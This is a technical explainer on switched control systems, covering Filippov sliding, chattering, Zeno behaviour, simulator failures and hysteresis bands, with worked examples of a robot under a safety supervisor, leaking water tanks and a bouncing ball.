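A proof about one controller by itself usually shows that the state will reach the goal, or return to safety, if it follows that controller's path throughout. A sliding state follows neither controller's path, so these proofs do not necessarily apply to it.

Malmborg (1998), in *Analysis and Design of Hybrid Control Systems*, gives an example that switches between two stable systems. The state has two components, x₁ and x₂, and the switch happens where x₁ changes sign.

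| Region | Rate of change of x₁ | Rate of change of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≥ 0 | −5x₁ + x₂ | −10x₁ + x₂ |
| x₁ < 0 | −5x₁ − x₂ | 10x₁ + x₂ |

Either pair of equations, used everywhere, brings the state to the origin from any starting point, but the switched system does not. On the line x₁ = 0 with x₂ negative, the two modes' sideways velocities are equal and opposite, so the state slides along it with equal shares for the two modes. In both modes, the rate of change of x₂ there is x₂ itself, so the state's distance from the origin grows about 2.7-fold in every unit of time.

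Both systems move the state away from the origin on this line. Either one alone would also move it off the line, and once x₁ was far enough from 0, the term with the coefficient 10 would turn the state back. The switching prevents this because it changes the mode as soon as the state leaves the line. A chattering supervisor can interrupt a sound fallback's recovery in the same way.

Malmborg uses the example to refute a plausible rule for proving stability. Under this rule, each controller has its own Lyapunov function, which falls while that controller is active, and a switch is allowed only if the new controller's function is no higher than the old one's. Malmborg's two functions meet these conditions and are equal on the switching line. But on the sliding part of the line, each function falls at a rate of x₂² under its own controller and rises at 4.1x₂² under the other, so both rise if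 the controllers are active for equal shares of the time. Malmborg fixes the rule by also requiring each function to fall under the other controller wherever the two functions are equal. This is sufficient for stability, though probably not necessary.

The repair works because a smooth quantity's rate of change depends linearly on the velocity. If both controllers make the same quantity fall, every average of their velocities makes it fall too. For the same reason, if neither controller ever approaches an obstacle faster than 1 metre per second, the sliding robot does not either. But two controllers that would each eventually bring the robot to a goal may fail to do so when they alternate, as the stalled robot shows.

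Averaging two control signals can make a system unstable even without a switching surface. In another of Malmborg's examples, each of two controllers stabilises the system on its own, but a fixed blend of one quarter of the first control signal and three quarters of the second makes it unstable.

### Repelling surfaces

At a repelling point, both controllers push the state away from the surface, and the model does not determine how a state on the surface will move. In Cortés's example, which reverses the earlier one, the velocity is +1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative. A state that starts at x = 0 may stay there forever, or it may leave in either direction at speed 1, immediately or after any length of time, so there are infinitely many Filippov solutions.

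According to Cortés, the solution is unique if the surface and the velocity fields are smooth enough and, at every surface point, at least one of the two velocities points across into the other controller's region. Crossing and attracting points meet the second condition, but repelling points do not. Westenbroek and colleagues assume that their systems have no repelling points. The 2026 paper *Boundary Hopf bifurcations in three-dimensional Filippov systems* instead includes them as repelling sliding regions, since the same average of velocities still gives a motion along the surface.

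A repelling surface can arise when a supervisor chooses between two ways of doing the same thing, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, but not when a fallback pushes the state back over the takeover threshold. In an exact model, the state would stay between the two routes only if it started exactly on the dividing surface, and the slightest disturbance would push it towards one of them.

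Measurement errors can keep the state near the switching surface for longer. Suppose the true x is slightly positive, so the correct velocity is +1, but the sensor reports a negative value. The supervisor then applies −1, which moves the state back towards the surface. If the error changes sign at the right moments, the state can stay there indefinitely. According to *Uniting Nesterov and Heavy Ball Methods for Uniform Global Asymptotic Stability* (2022), this can happen with arbitrarily small noise if the state starts close enough to the surface. As the noise shrinks to zero, the path approaches the solution that stays on the surface, so that solution describes a possible failure of a real system, including one that chooses between learned policies.

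This weakness is hard to avoid in some control problems. *Stability and stabilization* describes a system whose state moves round circles, clockwise to the right of a dividing line and anticlockwise to the left, so the two directions diverge at the top of each circle. No continuous rule can steer this system to its target from every starting point, so a controller without memory must switch abruptly somewhere. A discontinuous rule works with exact measurements, but small errors near the dividing line can repeatedly reverse its choice.

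### Filippov's average and Utkin's equivalent control

Filippov's rule averages the velocities that the two control commands produce. The control engineer Vadim Utkin proposed a different calculation, called equivalent control. It solves for a single intermediate command that would keep the state on the surface, and uses the velocity that this command produces.

Malmborg compares Filippov's average with equivalent control using the example of a car that should follow a straight line. The car drives at speed 1, and its controller points it 1 radian (about 57 degrees) to the right when it is left of the line, and 1 radian to the left when it is right of it. Both headings move the car forwards at cos(1), or about 0.54. Filippov's average cancels the sideways motion and gives a forward speed of 0.54, the same as a car that zigzags tightly along the line. Equivalent control uses the intermediate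 heading that keeps the car on the line, which is straight ahead, and gives a forward speed of 1.

The two rules can even disagree about direction. Bonet, Seara and colleagues (2016), in *A unified approach to explain contrary effects of hysteresis and smoothing*, use an example that goes back to Filippov and Utkin. The command u is +1 above the line y = 0 and −1 below it, and the velocities are

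rate of change of x = 0.3 + u³, rate of change of y = −0.5 − u.

The velocity is (1.3, −1.5) above the line and (−0.7, 0.5) below it. Filippov's rule averages the two, and the vertical parts cancel when the upper velocity has a weight of 0.5/(0.5 + 1.5) = 1/4. The horizontal velocity is then 1/4 × 1.3 − 3/4 × 0.7 = −0.2, so the state slides left. Utkin's rule uses the equivalent control u = −0.5, which makes the vertical velocity zero. This gives a horizontal velocity of 0.3 − 0.125 = +0.175, so the state slides right.

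The two rules disagree because of the cube. If the velocity is affine in the command u (a fixed part plus a part proportional to u), averaging the two velocities gives the same result as averaging the two commands, so the rules agree. Bonet and colleagues point out that Utkin advised using equivalent control only in this case.

The right rule depends on how the physical switch works. Bonet and colleagues prove that if the command jumps between its two values with a small hysteresis band, the motion stays close to Filippov's solution over any fixed period. If the command instead changes smoothly across a thin layer, the motion stays close to Utkin's solution. In both cases, the error is at most a constant times the width of the band or layer. Malmborg similarly concludes that Filippov's average suits the car if it turns quickly but detects late that it has crossed the line, and that equivalent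 control is perhaps better if it turns slowly.

Filippov's rule applies when the supervisor hands over control completely, because the machine receives only one controller's command at any moment. The rule may not apply if the actuators are slow. For example, if the steering cannot keep up with the switching, the wheels settle near an angle between the two that the controllers command.

Smoothing can lead to Filippov's solution instead of Utkin's if it blends the two velocities rather than the two commands. Westenbroek and colleagues blend the velocities across a thin layer and prove that the result approaches Filippov's solution as the layer shrinks.

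Suda (2019), in *A characterization of Filippov vector fields*, finds that Filippov's average is the only rule for the sliding velocity that meets a few requirements. The sliding velocity must depend only on the two velocities at that point, and it must not depend on the choice of coordinates. It must also vary smoothly as the two velocities change, and agree with them when they are equal. The result does not cover equivalent control, because that method also uses information about intermediate commands.

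### Sliding by design and by accident

Engineers sometimes create sliding motion on purpose, in a method called sliding-mode control. As Cortés describes it, the designer chooses a surface along which the system would behave well, then designs a controller for each side that drives the state towards the surface.

A block of unit mass shows how sliding along the switching surface can cancel an unknown disturbance. Let z be the block's distance from a target and v its velocity, and suppose an unknown force d, of magnitude at most 1, acts on it. The switching surface is z + v = 0. On it, v = −z, so the distance to the target shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 in every unit of time. The controller applies a force of −v − 2 when z + v is positive and −v + 2 when z + v is negative. The sum z + v then changes at a rate of −2 + d or 2 + d respectively, so it moves towards zero at a speed of at least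 1. Once the block is on the surface, the rapid switching between −2 and +2 averages out to −d, so the disturbance has no effect on the block's motion even though the controller does not measure it.

A safety supervisor can produce the same kind of motion. The fallback is designed to push the state inwards, and the task policy pushes it outwards wherever the task leads that way, often because its design or training didn't account for the surface. Together they meet the sliding condition, but they were never meant to alternate, so nobody designed the resulting motion along the surface.

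A designer can still calculate this motion in advance. The formula uses only the two velocities at each surface point, and a neural network's command is easy to compute for any state. Checking a large sample of surface points would show where the state slides, in which direction, and where it might stall.

### Where the idealisation breaks down

The wall example ignores inertia. In a heavier robot, the controllers set the acceleration, and the velocity cannot jump. If the switching surface depends only on position, the normal velocity is the robot's current speed across it, which is the same under both controllers, so the state crosses the surface instead of sliding. In Cortés's example, a constant force of 1 always pushes a unit mass towards x = 0. The mass swings back and forth forever, and if it passes 0 at speed v, it travels v²/2 further before turning back. If the threshold also depends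 on speed, as it does when a supervisor allows for stopping distance, the normal velocity also depends on the acceleration, which differs between the controllers, and sliding becomes possible again.

A slow sensor has a similar effect. Malmborg adds a lag to the sensor of the line-following car, so the controller switches when the delayed reading changes sign. The car now weaves around the line in shrinking loops. If one loop begins at a small distance r from the line, the next begins at about r − 1.58r², so a distance of 0.1 falls to about 0.084. Each loop takes less time than the one before, but the loops shrink so slowly that their durations add up to infinity. The car switches infinitely often but never settles on the line in a finite time, so there is no Zeno time.

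Filippov's rule no longer determines the motion where two switching surfaces cross, as Andò, Edwards and Guglielmi (2023) explain in *Nonuniqueness phenomena in discontinuous dynamical systems and their regularizations*. A supervisor might have one threshold for the distance to a wall and another for battery temperature, each of which changes part of the control. Four modes then meet at the crossing. Their weights must add up to 1, which leaves three free choices, but staying on both surfaces imposes only two conditions, so a family of sliding velocities can satisfy them.

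Malmborg's simulations show that the sliding velocity can depend on details of the switches. In one system with two relays, each with its own hysteresis band, the state slid along the intersection of the switching surfaces at about 2.34 when the bands were equally wide. When one band was 20 times narrower than the other, the velocity was about 2.27 or 1.92, depending on which band was narrower. In another system, the starting point alone determined whether the state slid at +1, −1 or something in between.

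Researchers have tried to remove the ambiguity by replacing each abrupt switch with a steep but smooth one. Kaklamanos (2019), in *Regularization and geometry of piecewise smooth systems with intersecting discontinuity sets*, finds that if this yields two possible sliding motions, at most one is stable. But Andò and colleagues give an example in which the same stationary point on the intersection is stable with one common shape of smooth switch and unstable with another, and conclude that no general rule can resolve such cases. *Jitter in Dynamical Systems with Intersecting Discontinuity Surfaces* (2016) reports that even a unique sliding motion may be highly sensitive to small changes in the velocity fields. To predict the motion of a supervised system at such an intersection, an engineer has to model the delay, band or smoothing of each switch.

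## What do real and simulated systems do where the ideal model switches infinitely fast?

A real system switches at a finite rate, which depends mainly on how long its supervisor takes to respond. Where the ideal model has a Zeno execution, the real system continues past the Zeno time, and small details of the switching mechanism can determine what it does next. A simulator can use only the details in its model, so it may slow to a halt, miss switches, or compute motion that no real system would show.

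### The cycle that delay produces

Suppose the supervisor of the robot near the wall needs a time t to hand over control after the robot crosses the switching surface. As before, the task policy approaches at speed a and the fallback retreats at speed b. When x rises past 0, the task policy keeps driving for a time t and takes the robot a distance at beyond the surface. The fallback then brings the robot back to x = 0, but it also keeps control for a time t too long, and takes the robot a distance bt to the other side. The robot therefore swings over a distance of

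(a + b)t.

The task policy covers this distance at speed a and the fallback covers it at speed b, so a full cycle lasts

(a + b)t × (1/a + 1/b).

In the wall example, a is 1 metre per second and b is 2. With a delay of 0.02 seconds, the robot moves between 2 centimetres beyond the surface and 4 centimetres short of it. The task policy takes 0.06 seconds to cross these 6 centimetres and the fallback takes 0.03. Each cycle therefore lasts 0.09 seconds and includes two switches, or about 22 switches a second.

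Halving the delay halves the swing and doubles the switching rate. For a given delay, switching is fastest when the two speeds are equal, and the cycle then lasts four times the delay. A delay of 0.02 seconds therefore limits any pair of constant speeds to 25 switches a second. A fallback that retreats at 4 metres per second instead of 2 lowers the rate to 16 a second, because it carries the robot further back each time.

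The fallback still drives for a third of the time, so the robot progresses at the sliding velocity of 2/3 of a metre per second. The sliding solution leaves out the 2 centimetres beyond the surface, which a designer has to allow for when choosing where to put the takeover threshold.

### Sampling, noise and random pushes

Sampling adds a delay that ranges from almost zero, if the robot crosses the surface just before the supervisor reads its sensors, to almost a full sampling period, if it crosses just after. Any time spent computing and moving the actuators adds to this delay.

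The earlier example with a 50-millisecond period fits the same formula, with a different delay in each direction. The supervisor responds 50 milliseconds after the crossing on the way up and 25 milliseconds after it on the way down. The swing is 1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.025 = 0.1 metres, which gives the 150-millisecond cycle found earlier. Other speeds give a less regular pattern. For example, if the fallback retreats at 1.5 metres per second, cycles of 100 and 150 milliseconds alternate.

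Measurement noise can add switches even where the ideal model has only one. Suppose both controllers take the robot across the surface in the same direction at 0.1 metres per second. The supervisor reads the position every 10 milliseconds, and each reading has an independent random error, equally likely to take any value up to 1 centimetre either way. The robot spends 0.2 seconds within 1 centimetre of the surface, so about 20 readings could fall on either side of it. The supervisor then switches about 7 times on average during the crossing. Reading the sensor ten times as often, with equally noisy readings, would raise the average to about 67.

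Random pushes on the robot can have this effect even with a perfect sensor. The usual model of such pushes is Brownian motion, in which the position changes by independent random amounts in successive periods. Once a Brownian path reaches a line, it crosses the line infinitely often in the period immediately afterwards, however short. An ideal supervisor with that line as its only threshold would switch at every crossing. A real supervisor's delay and sampling period limit the number of switches.

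### What chattering does to a machine

The robot's supervisor switches 22 times a second, or about 80,000 times an hour. Each switch changes the robot's velocity across the surface by 3 metres per second. The example treats this change as instantaneous and ignores the demands on the hardware, but a real robot's motors and gears have to produce it, and they wear faster as a result.

Chattering can also shake parts of the machine that the designer's model leaves out, which engineers call exciting unmodelled dynamics. A 0.09-second cycle produces oscillations in the command at about 11 hertz and at multiples such as 22 and 44 hertz. If the robot carries a flexible mast that naturally sways at one of these frequencies, the switching can make it sway strongly, which a model that treats the robot as a rigid body would not predict. Changing the delay or the sampling period changes the frequencies,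 so a software update could start or stop such a vibration.

*Behavior Based Robotics Using Regularized Hybrid Automata* (Egerstedt, Johansson and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment that shows the loss of performance. A Nomad 200 mobile robot with 16 ultrasonic sensors had one controller that headed for a goal and another that moved directly away from any obstacle closer than a set distance. The team ran three versions from the same starting point in the robot's simulator. In one, the two controllers acted together and the robot moved smoothly round the obstacle, but in another, the supervisor switched abruptly between them and the robot chattered. The team judged the abrupt-switching design unsuccessful, and attributed the chattering, where the robot should have slid, to dynamics that their analysis had ignored.

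The third version kept the abrupt switches but added a mode for sliding along the boundary. In this mode, the robot follows Filippov's average of the two controllers' velocities, which the program can calculate automatically because the avoidance controller always pushes at right angles to the boundary. The resulting path was satisfactory, with only one mode active at a time. The team compared plots of the paths but reported no times or distances, so the experiment does not show how much the chattering reduced performance.

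### The tanks after minute 2

A sliding mode cannot do the same for the two water tanks, because the inflow of 4 litres per minute is too small to keep both tanks at their minimum levels. The ideal model stops at minute 2, with 1 litre in each tank.

A regularisation is a small change to an ideal model, such as a delay, that removes infinitely fast switching. In *On the regularization of Zeno hybrid automata* (1999), Johansson and colleagues used the tanks and the bouncing ball to show that a regularisation can extend a Zeno execution past its Zeno time, and that different regularisations may extend it differently. They either delayed each switch briefly or introduced hysteresis in the state, according to *Regularization of chattering phenomena via bounded variation control* (2013).

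The tank example shows how much the choice matters. Once both tanks are below their minimums, the supervisor's rule requires the hose to leave each tank as soon as it arrives. If every move takes the same short time, and water keeps flowing into the old tank until the move is complete, the hose spends equal time at each tank and each receives 2 litres per minute. Zheng and colleagues report the same result for a delay that shrinks to zero. Water drains from tank 1 at 2 litres per minute, so its level stays constant, while tank 2 drains at 3 litres per minute and runs dry a minute later.

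The outcome changes if the hose takes longer to leave one tank than the other, or if it moves only after the levels have changed by a small amount. The table shows the limit in each case as the delays or amounts shrink to zero.

| How the hose moves | Tank 1 receives (litres/minute) | Tank 2 receives (litres/minute) | First to run dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every move takes the same short time | 2 | 2 | tank 2, at 3 minutes |
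| Leaving tank 2 takes twice as long as leaving tank 1 | 1.33 | 2.67 | tank 1, at 3.5 minutes |
| The hose moves once the other tank has lost a small fixed amount since the last move | 1.6 | 2.4 | tank 2, at about 3.7 minutes |
| The hose moves once the level in the other tank is lower by a small fixed amount | 1.5 | 2.5 | both, at 4 minutes |

In every row, the two tanks together lose 1 litre per minute, but either tank may run dry first, or both may run dry at once. Making the hose faster does not determine which of these happens. In the first two rows, the outcome depends on the ratio of the two delays, which can stay the same however short both delays become.

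Noise is another possible regularisation. In *The probabilistic convolution regularization of Zeno hybrid systems*, Belgacem, Bensalah and colleagues assume that the sensors cannot detect exactly when a tank reaches its minimum. They replace each mode's velocity with an average of the two modes' velocities, weighted by the probability that the level is on each side of the minimum. As the noise shrinks to zero, each tank receives half the inflow while both are below their minimums. In one of their simulations, the outflows are 1.5 and 3.5 and the inflow is 4. Half the inflow would raise the first tank above its minimum, so that tank stays at its minimum and the second drains at a rate of 1.

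The ball's behaviour after the Zeno time is less open to question, because a real ball comes to rest on the floor. The equations alone do not guarantee this. *Declarative Semantics of the Hybrid Constraint Language HydLa* (2019) gives a program for the ball that has a single solution up to the Zeno time, but afterwards allows the ball to fall through the floor. An extra rule prevents this by keeping the height at zero once the height and velocity are both zero. Egerstedt and colleagues get the same result by modelling the floor as a very stiff spring.

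Johansson, Lygeros and colleagues (2000) note in *Hybrid Automata* that one or both of the real water tanks will drain, and that exactly what happens depends on the dynamics of the switch, which the model treats as instantaneous.

### Proofs about the ideal supervisor

As the tank example showed, a correct proof about an ideal supervisor can still miss the failure, and verification software does not necessarily warn about this. Konečný, Taha and colleagues reviewed the tools of the time in *Enclosing the behavior of a hybrid automaton* (2016) and found that most did not handle Zeno systems. KeYMaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, explicitly assumed that the model had no Zeno behaviour. Flow*, which calculates the states a system can reach, required the user to set a maximum number of switches. SpaceEx finished its calculation on some Zeno systems, but it was unclear whether the results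 were sound.

Chattering can also make a real machine behave differently from the ideal model used in a proof, even when the ideal solution continues forever. A robot with a 50-millisecond sampling period can overshoot the switching surface by up to 5 centimetres, so it could hit a wall 3 centimetres beyond the surface even if the proof about the sliding solution is correct.

It is safer to include the delay, the sampling period and the sensor error in the model and verify that model instead. Each should cover a range of values, and the delays for takeover and return should vary separately. If the two delays were always equal, tank 2 would always run dry first, and the check would miss the case in the second row of the table, where tank 1 does.

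### How simulators fail

A simulator advances the state in small time steps, so it has to locate switches that fall between steps. It usually checks whether some quantity, such as the ball's height, has changed sign during the step. If so, it narrows down the time of the crossing, applies the switch and continues from there. Near a Zeno time, both the sign check and what follows it can fail.

Konečný and colleagues simulated the bouncing ball in five tools: Simulink, SystemModeler, OpenModelica, Charon and Yampa. They first set the ball to bounce when its height was exactly zero. It was not clear how to express this condition directly in Simulink, and none of the other four tools detected it. In most of them the ball fell through the floor, while SystemModeler warned about the exact comparison and then reported an error. A simulated height normally jumps from slightly above zero to slightly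 below without equalling zero.

The team then changed the condition to a height of zero or less, with these results:

- In OpenModelica, the ball still fell through the floor.
- Charon and Yampa continued past the Zeno time, because they do not try to detect every bounce.
- SystemModeler, and Simulink with one version of the model, ran more and more slowly as they approached the Zeno time.
- With a slightly different model, Simulink gave up on detecting bounces after a preset number of them, if little had changed between one and the next.

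Konečný and colleagues prefer the tools that get stuck, because those at least try to detect every bounce. This preference makes sense for someone testing a supervisor, because a halt is easier to notice than skipped switches in a complete and plausible plot. Simulink's workaround avoids the halt but guarantees nothing about the motion that follows. These results are for versions from before 2016. MathWorks still addresses the difficulty in its Simulink example *Simulation of Bouncing Ball*, which models the ball in two ways to show different approaches to Zeno behaviour.

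A simulated ball can fall through a floor even when the condition for a bounce allows for heights below zero. Suppose the simulator registers a bounce when the ball is already 0.1 millimetres below the floor. With gravity at 10 metres per second squared, the ball must leave at about 4.5 centimetres per second or more to get back above the floor. A ball that first leaves the floor at 10 metres per second and keeps half its speed at each bounce is slower than that after the eighth bounce, so it stays below the floor. If the simulator triggers a bounce only when the height changes from positive to negative, no further bounce occurs and the ball keeps falling.

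More accurate detection makes the simulation stall instead. Each bounce takes some computing time, as Zheng and colleagues point out, so a simulator that handles every bounce can never finish infinitely many of them. Limited numerical precision also causes a stall, because most simulators store time to about 16 significant digits. After about 50 bounces, this ball's flights are too short to change a clock that reads almost 4 seconds, so the bounces continue but simulated time stops advancing.

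### Simulating past the Zeno time

One solution is to give the model a mode for what happens afterwards. Zheng and colleagues propose a systematic way to find where such modes are needed. They look for cycles of switches that can return a state to exactly where it was without any time passing. For each such cycle, they add a mode whose domain is the set of these states. For the ball, the only such state is height zero and velocity zero, so the ball cannot move in the new mode, and no further information is needed.

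For the tanks, the new mode also needs a velocity. Zheng and colleagues give each tank half the inflow, which they describe as one possible scenario. This choice matches the first row of the table but not the other three. In general, their method finds where the model is incomplete, but someone who knows the machine has to supply the missing motion.

Another approach changes the switching surfaces instead of adding modes. *On the Relaxation of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2017) attaches a thin strip to each surface, so that a switch no longer happens at a single instant. The paper simulates a bouncing ball, whose Zeno time is known exactly, and measures how far the simulated height or speed strays from zero after that time. This error shrinks almost in proportion to the time step. The theory does not guarantee that rate for the ball, because its velocity field runs parallel to the switching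 surface at the point where the bounces accumulate.

Programs that simulate mechanical systems with impacts can avoid detecting individual bounces by advancing in fixed time steps and making each step obey the constraint that the ball stay above the floor. Konečný and colleagues note that this works for some Zeno systems, but the user has to add the constraints to the model explicitly.

Their own method calculates bounds that are certain to contain the model's solution, even if it switches infinitely often. It works with boxes, which give a lower and an upper limit for every variable. For each short time interval, it goes through these steps:

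1. Calculate a box that contains every state the system could reach during the interval without switching.
2. Find every switch whose guard overlaps the box. Each of these might happen during the interval.
3. For each possible switch, apply the reset to the overlapping part, and calculate a new box for the motion that could follow.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the new boxes, but stop following any box that lies inside an earlier box for the same mode.

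The last step makes the method work for Zeno systems. If the box after the second bounce lies inside the box after the first, the calculation has already included everything that could follow the second bounce, so no later bounce can take the ball outside the boxes. The calculation therefore covers infinitely many bounces in a finite number of steps, without finding the time of any of them.

The new boxes do not always fit inside old ones, so the program aborts when it has built too many. Konečný and colleagues report that the method appears to work for Zeno systems with a stable finite orbit. The bounds can also be too loose to be useful, because each box includes combinations of height and speed that the ball could never have. The user can tighten them by adding facts that already follow from the model. The team added a variable for energy to the ball model and one for the total amount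 of water to the tank model.

If the model includes a mode for the motion after the Zeno time, the bounds also cover that motion. Otherwise, they contain all the model's solutions that start close to the Zeno point, which can help the user design the missing mode. The bounds cannot account for effects the model leaves out, such as a slow hose or a noisy sensor.

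## How does a hysteresis band slow the switching, and how wide should it be?

A hysteresis band slows the switching because the state must cross the whole band between switches. If the band has width h and the state never moves across it faster than v, switches are at least h/v apart. The band has to be more than twice as wide as the largest measurement error, and it should extend from the takeover threshold towards the safe side. Widening it makes switches rarer but does not necessarily reduce the share of time the fallback is in control.

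### Two thresholds and one bit of memory

For the robot near the wall, we keep the takeover threshold at x = 0 and put the return threshold at x = −0.6, which is 0.6 metres further from the wall. The supervisor then follows this rule:

| Controller now driving | x at or below −0.6 | x between −0.6 and 0 | x at or above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy | keep it | keep it | switch to the fallback |
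| Fallback | switch to the task policy | keep it | keep it |

Inside the band, either controller could be active at a given position, so the supervisor has to store one bit recording which one is. In *Robust Hybrid Control Systems*, Sanfelice (2007) models this bit as a logic variable that changes only at a switch.

With two thresholds, the robot's equations have an ordinary solution that lasts forever, whereas with a single threshold they had none after the robot reached the surface. The robot reaches x = 0 under the task policy, the fallback takes 0.3 seconds to bring it back to −0.6 at 2 metres per second, the task policy takes 0.6 seconds to return it to 0, and the cycle repeats.

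The width of the band and the robot's speed determine the minimum time between switches. Just after a takeover, the robot is at x = 0, and the next switch can happen only at x = −h. If the robot crosses the band at a speed of at most v, it needs at least h/v to get there, and the same holds in the other direction. Any period of length T contains at most 1 + vT/h switches, which is finite, so the model cannot have a Zeno execution. In the wall example, h is 0.6 metres and v is 2 metres per second, so the minimum time between switches is 0.6/2 = 0.3 seconds.

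This proof assumes exact measurements, a limit on the speed, and switches that don't change the state. The two thresholds must also be at least h apart everywhere, because if they meet at some point, there is no minimum distance to cross between switches. If the thresholds are two levels of a smooth function g of the state, h is the difference between the levels and v is the fastest rate at which either controller can change g.

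### The length of a cycle

As before, let a be the speed at which the task policy approaches the takeover threshold and b the speed at which the fallback retreats. The task policy crosses the band in h/a and the fallback in h/b, so a full cycle lasts

h(1/a + 1/b),

or 0.9 seconds in the example. If each handover takes an additional time t, the robot overshoots the takeover threshold by at and the return threshold by bt. It then swings over a distance of h + (a + b)t, and the cycle lasts

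(h + (a + b)t)(1/a + 1/b).

With a delay of 0.02 seconds, the swing is 0.66 metres and the cycle lasts 0.99 seconds. The next table compares these values with those for other band widths, including the earlier case without a band.

| Band width (m) | Cycle (s) | Switches per second | Furthest distance behind the takeover threshold (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 22 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 8.3 | 0.14 |
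| 0.6 | 0.99 | 2.0 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 3.09 | 0.65 | 2.04 |

The fallback drives for 0.33 of the 0.99 seconds, which is still a third of the time. Both controllers cover the same distance in each cycle, so the ratio of their times depends only on their speeds. The robot makes 0.66 metres of progress per cycle, or 2/3 of a metre per second, the same as when it slid along the surface.

A stalled robot therefore stays stalled on average. In each cycle, the task policy gains 0.66 metres and the fallback that retraces the robot's path loses the same distance. The robot now moves back and forth along a visible stretch of path instead of trembling at one point. Similarly, a narrow band would not stabilise Malmborg's pair of systems, because the motion would stay close to the Filippov solution, which moves away from the target.

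The fallback's share of the time can change if the speeds vary across the band. Suppose the fallback retreats at 2 metres per second at the takeover threshold but slows evenly with distance to 1 at the return threshold. Without delay, it then needs 0.42 seconds to cross the band instead of 0.3, and its share of the time rises from 33% to 41%. A wide band can also bring the robot back to places where a learned task policy chooses another route, which might end a stall. But a designer who wants the task policy to drive more of the time would do better to change the speeds, for example by making the fallback faster.

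### Measurement error

Suppose the measured position can differ from the true one by up to e in either direction. The fallback takes over when the reading reaches 0, at which point the true position may be as low as −e. The next reading could be another e lower, at −2e, even if the robot has not moved. If the band is narrower than that, the supervisor can immediately return control to the task policy, and the next error can trigger another takeover. To prevent this,

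h > 2e.

The robot then has to travel at least h − 2e between switches, so the minimum time between them becomes (h − 2e)/v. A designer can rearrange this formula to find the width. If the robot moves at 2 metres per second, errors can be up to 5 centimetres, and switches should be at least a quarter of a second apart, the band has to be at least 2 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.25 = 0.6 metres wide.

The same rule removes the extra switches in the earlier example of a robot slowly crossing a single threshold with a noisy sensor. Sensor errors of up to 1 centimetre caused about 7 switches per crossing on average. A band slightly wider than 2 centimetres reduces this to exactly one.

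Sanfelice gives an example in which the band also determines whether the system reaches its target. A point on a line should go to 0 or 6, whichever is nearer, so a controller without memory changes its direction at 3, and small measurement errors can keep it there, as at any repelling surface. A controller with memory sends the point towards 0 until its measured position exceeds 4, or towards 6 until its measured position falls below 2. Without measurement error, the point then changes direction at most once. The band is 2 wide, so it protects against errors below 1. Sanfelice claims convergence for errors up to 2, but that bound is too high. With an error of 1.5, the readings for a point at 3 could alternate between 4.5 and 1.5, and each would reverse the point's direction.

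Noise can also leave such a model without a solution, even if the band is wide enough. Suppose the point is at 4 and heading for 0, the first reading is slightly too low, and all later readings are slightly too high. The point cannot switch at the first reading, and it cannot keep moving without a switch at the later ones. Sanfelice solves this by letting the conditions for switching and for continuing to move overlap, like those of the thermostat in *Modeling of Hybrid Systems*. The point may switch once the reading exceeds 4 but does not have to until it exceeds 5, with corresponding limits of 2 and 1 on the other side. A solution then exists for any error below 1.

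Some sensors have errors with no upper limit. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a wider band makes false switches rarer but never impossible. Suppose the robot stands exactly at the takeover threshold with the fallback in control, and the supervisor takes 100 readings a second with independent errors. A reading falls beyond the return threshold about once every 7 seconds if the band is three standard deviations wide, and about once every four months if it is six.

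### Where to put the band

The takeover threshold has to leave enough room for the fallback to recover. When the reading reaches 0, the true position may already be e, and the robot travels another at before the fallback has control. The takeover threshold therefore has to lie at least

e + at

inside the edge of the recoverable set, where a is the highest speed at which the task policy can approach. With an error of 5 centimetres and a delay of 0.02 seconds, this is 7 centimetres. If the supervisor samples the state at intervals, t has to include a full sampling period.

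The band's width does not appear in this formula because the band lies on the side of the takeover threshold away from the wall. The width would matter if the designer centred a 0.6-metre band on the original threshold, since the fallback would then take over 0.3 metres closer to the wall. In general, a designer should fix the takeover threshold first and then extend the band towards the safe side.

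The drawback of the band is therefore on the return side. In the example with a delay but no measurement error, the robot moves between 2 centimetres beyond the takeover threshold and 64 centimetres short of it, so on average it is 31 centimetres short, compared with 1 centimetre without the band. This matters if the robot has to inspect the wall, but not if its work is elsewhere. The swing also widens in proportion to the length of the cycle, so a cycle three times as long needs a swing three times as wide.

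A band also prolongs the intervention after a single disturbance. If a gust pushes the robot just over the takeover threshold, the fallback has to bring it back across the whole band, even if the task policy would have been safe much sooner. Retreating across the band takes 0.3 seconds at 2 metres per second, but 1.2 seconds with a gentler fallback that moves at 0.5 metres per second.

The point where the fallback brings the robot to rest also limits the width of the band. If the robot comes to rest at x = −0.4 but the return threshold is −0.6, it never reaches the threshold, and the task policy never regains control. The limit is stricter when measurements can be off by up to e, because the fallback must then be able to take the true position to −h − e to guarantee that a reading reaches the return threshold −h.

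### Random pushes

A band also prevents the infinitely many switches that Brownian motion causes at a single threshold, because a continuous path can cross a gap of fixed width only finitely many times in a finite period.

If each controller has a steady speed and the pushes have no preferred direction, the task policy takes h/a on average to cross the band and the fallback takes h/b, the same as without the pushes. The mean cycle is therefore still h(1/a + 1/b), and in the wall example the fallback still runs a third of the time.

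Individual intervals vary, however, and have no minimum length, because Brownian motion has no maximum speed. Suppose the pushes alone would give the robot's position a standard deviation of 0.3 metres after one second. With a 0.6-metre band, the task policy's intervals last 0.6 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.23 seconds, and about one in twenty is shorter than 0.3 seconds. The fallback's intervals average 0.3 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.08 seconds. If very short intervals would damage the machine, the supervisor needs a timer as well as a band.

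### A band for the water tanks

The two leaking tanks show that a second threshold does not always create a band. Both tanks start with 2 litres, and the supervisor moves the hose to the other tank whenever that tank falls to its minimum of 1 litre.

Letting each tank fall slightly below its minimum, to 0.9 litres, before moving the hose delays the Zeno point but does not remove it. Together the tanks now start with 2.2 litres above the new limits and still lose 1 litre per minute, so the switches accumulate after 2.2 minutes instead of 2, with 0.9 litres in each tank. This happens because each threshold applies to a different tank, and both tanks can reach their thresholds at once, however low the engineer sets them. The wall example avoids this because its thresholds are two levels of the same quantity, which cannot be at both levels at once.

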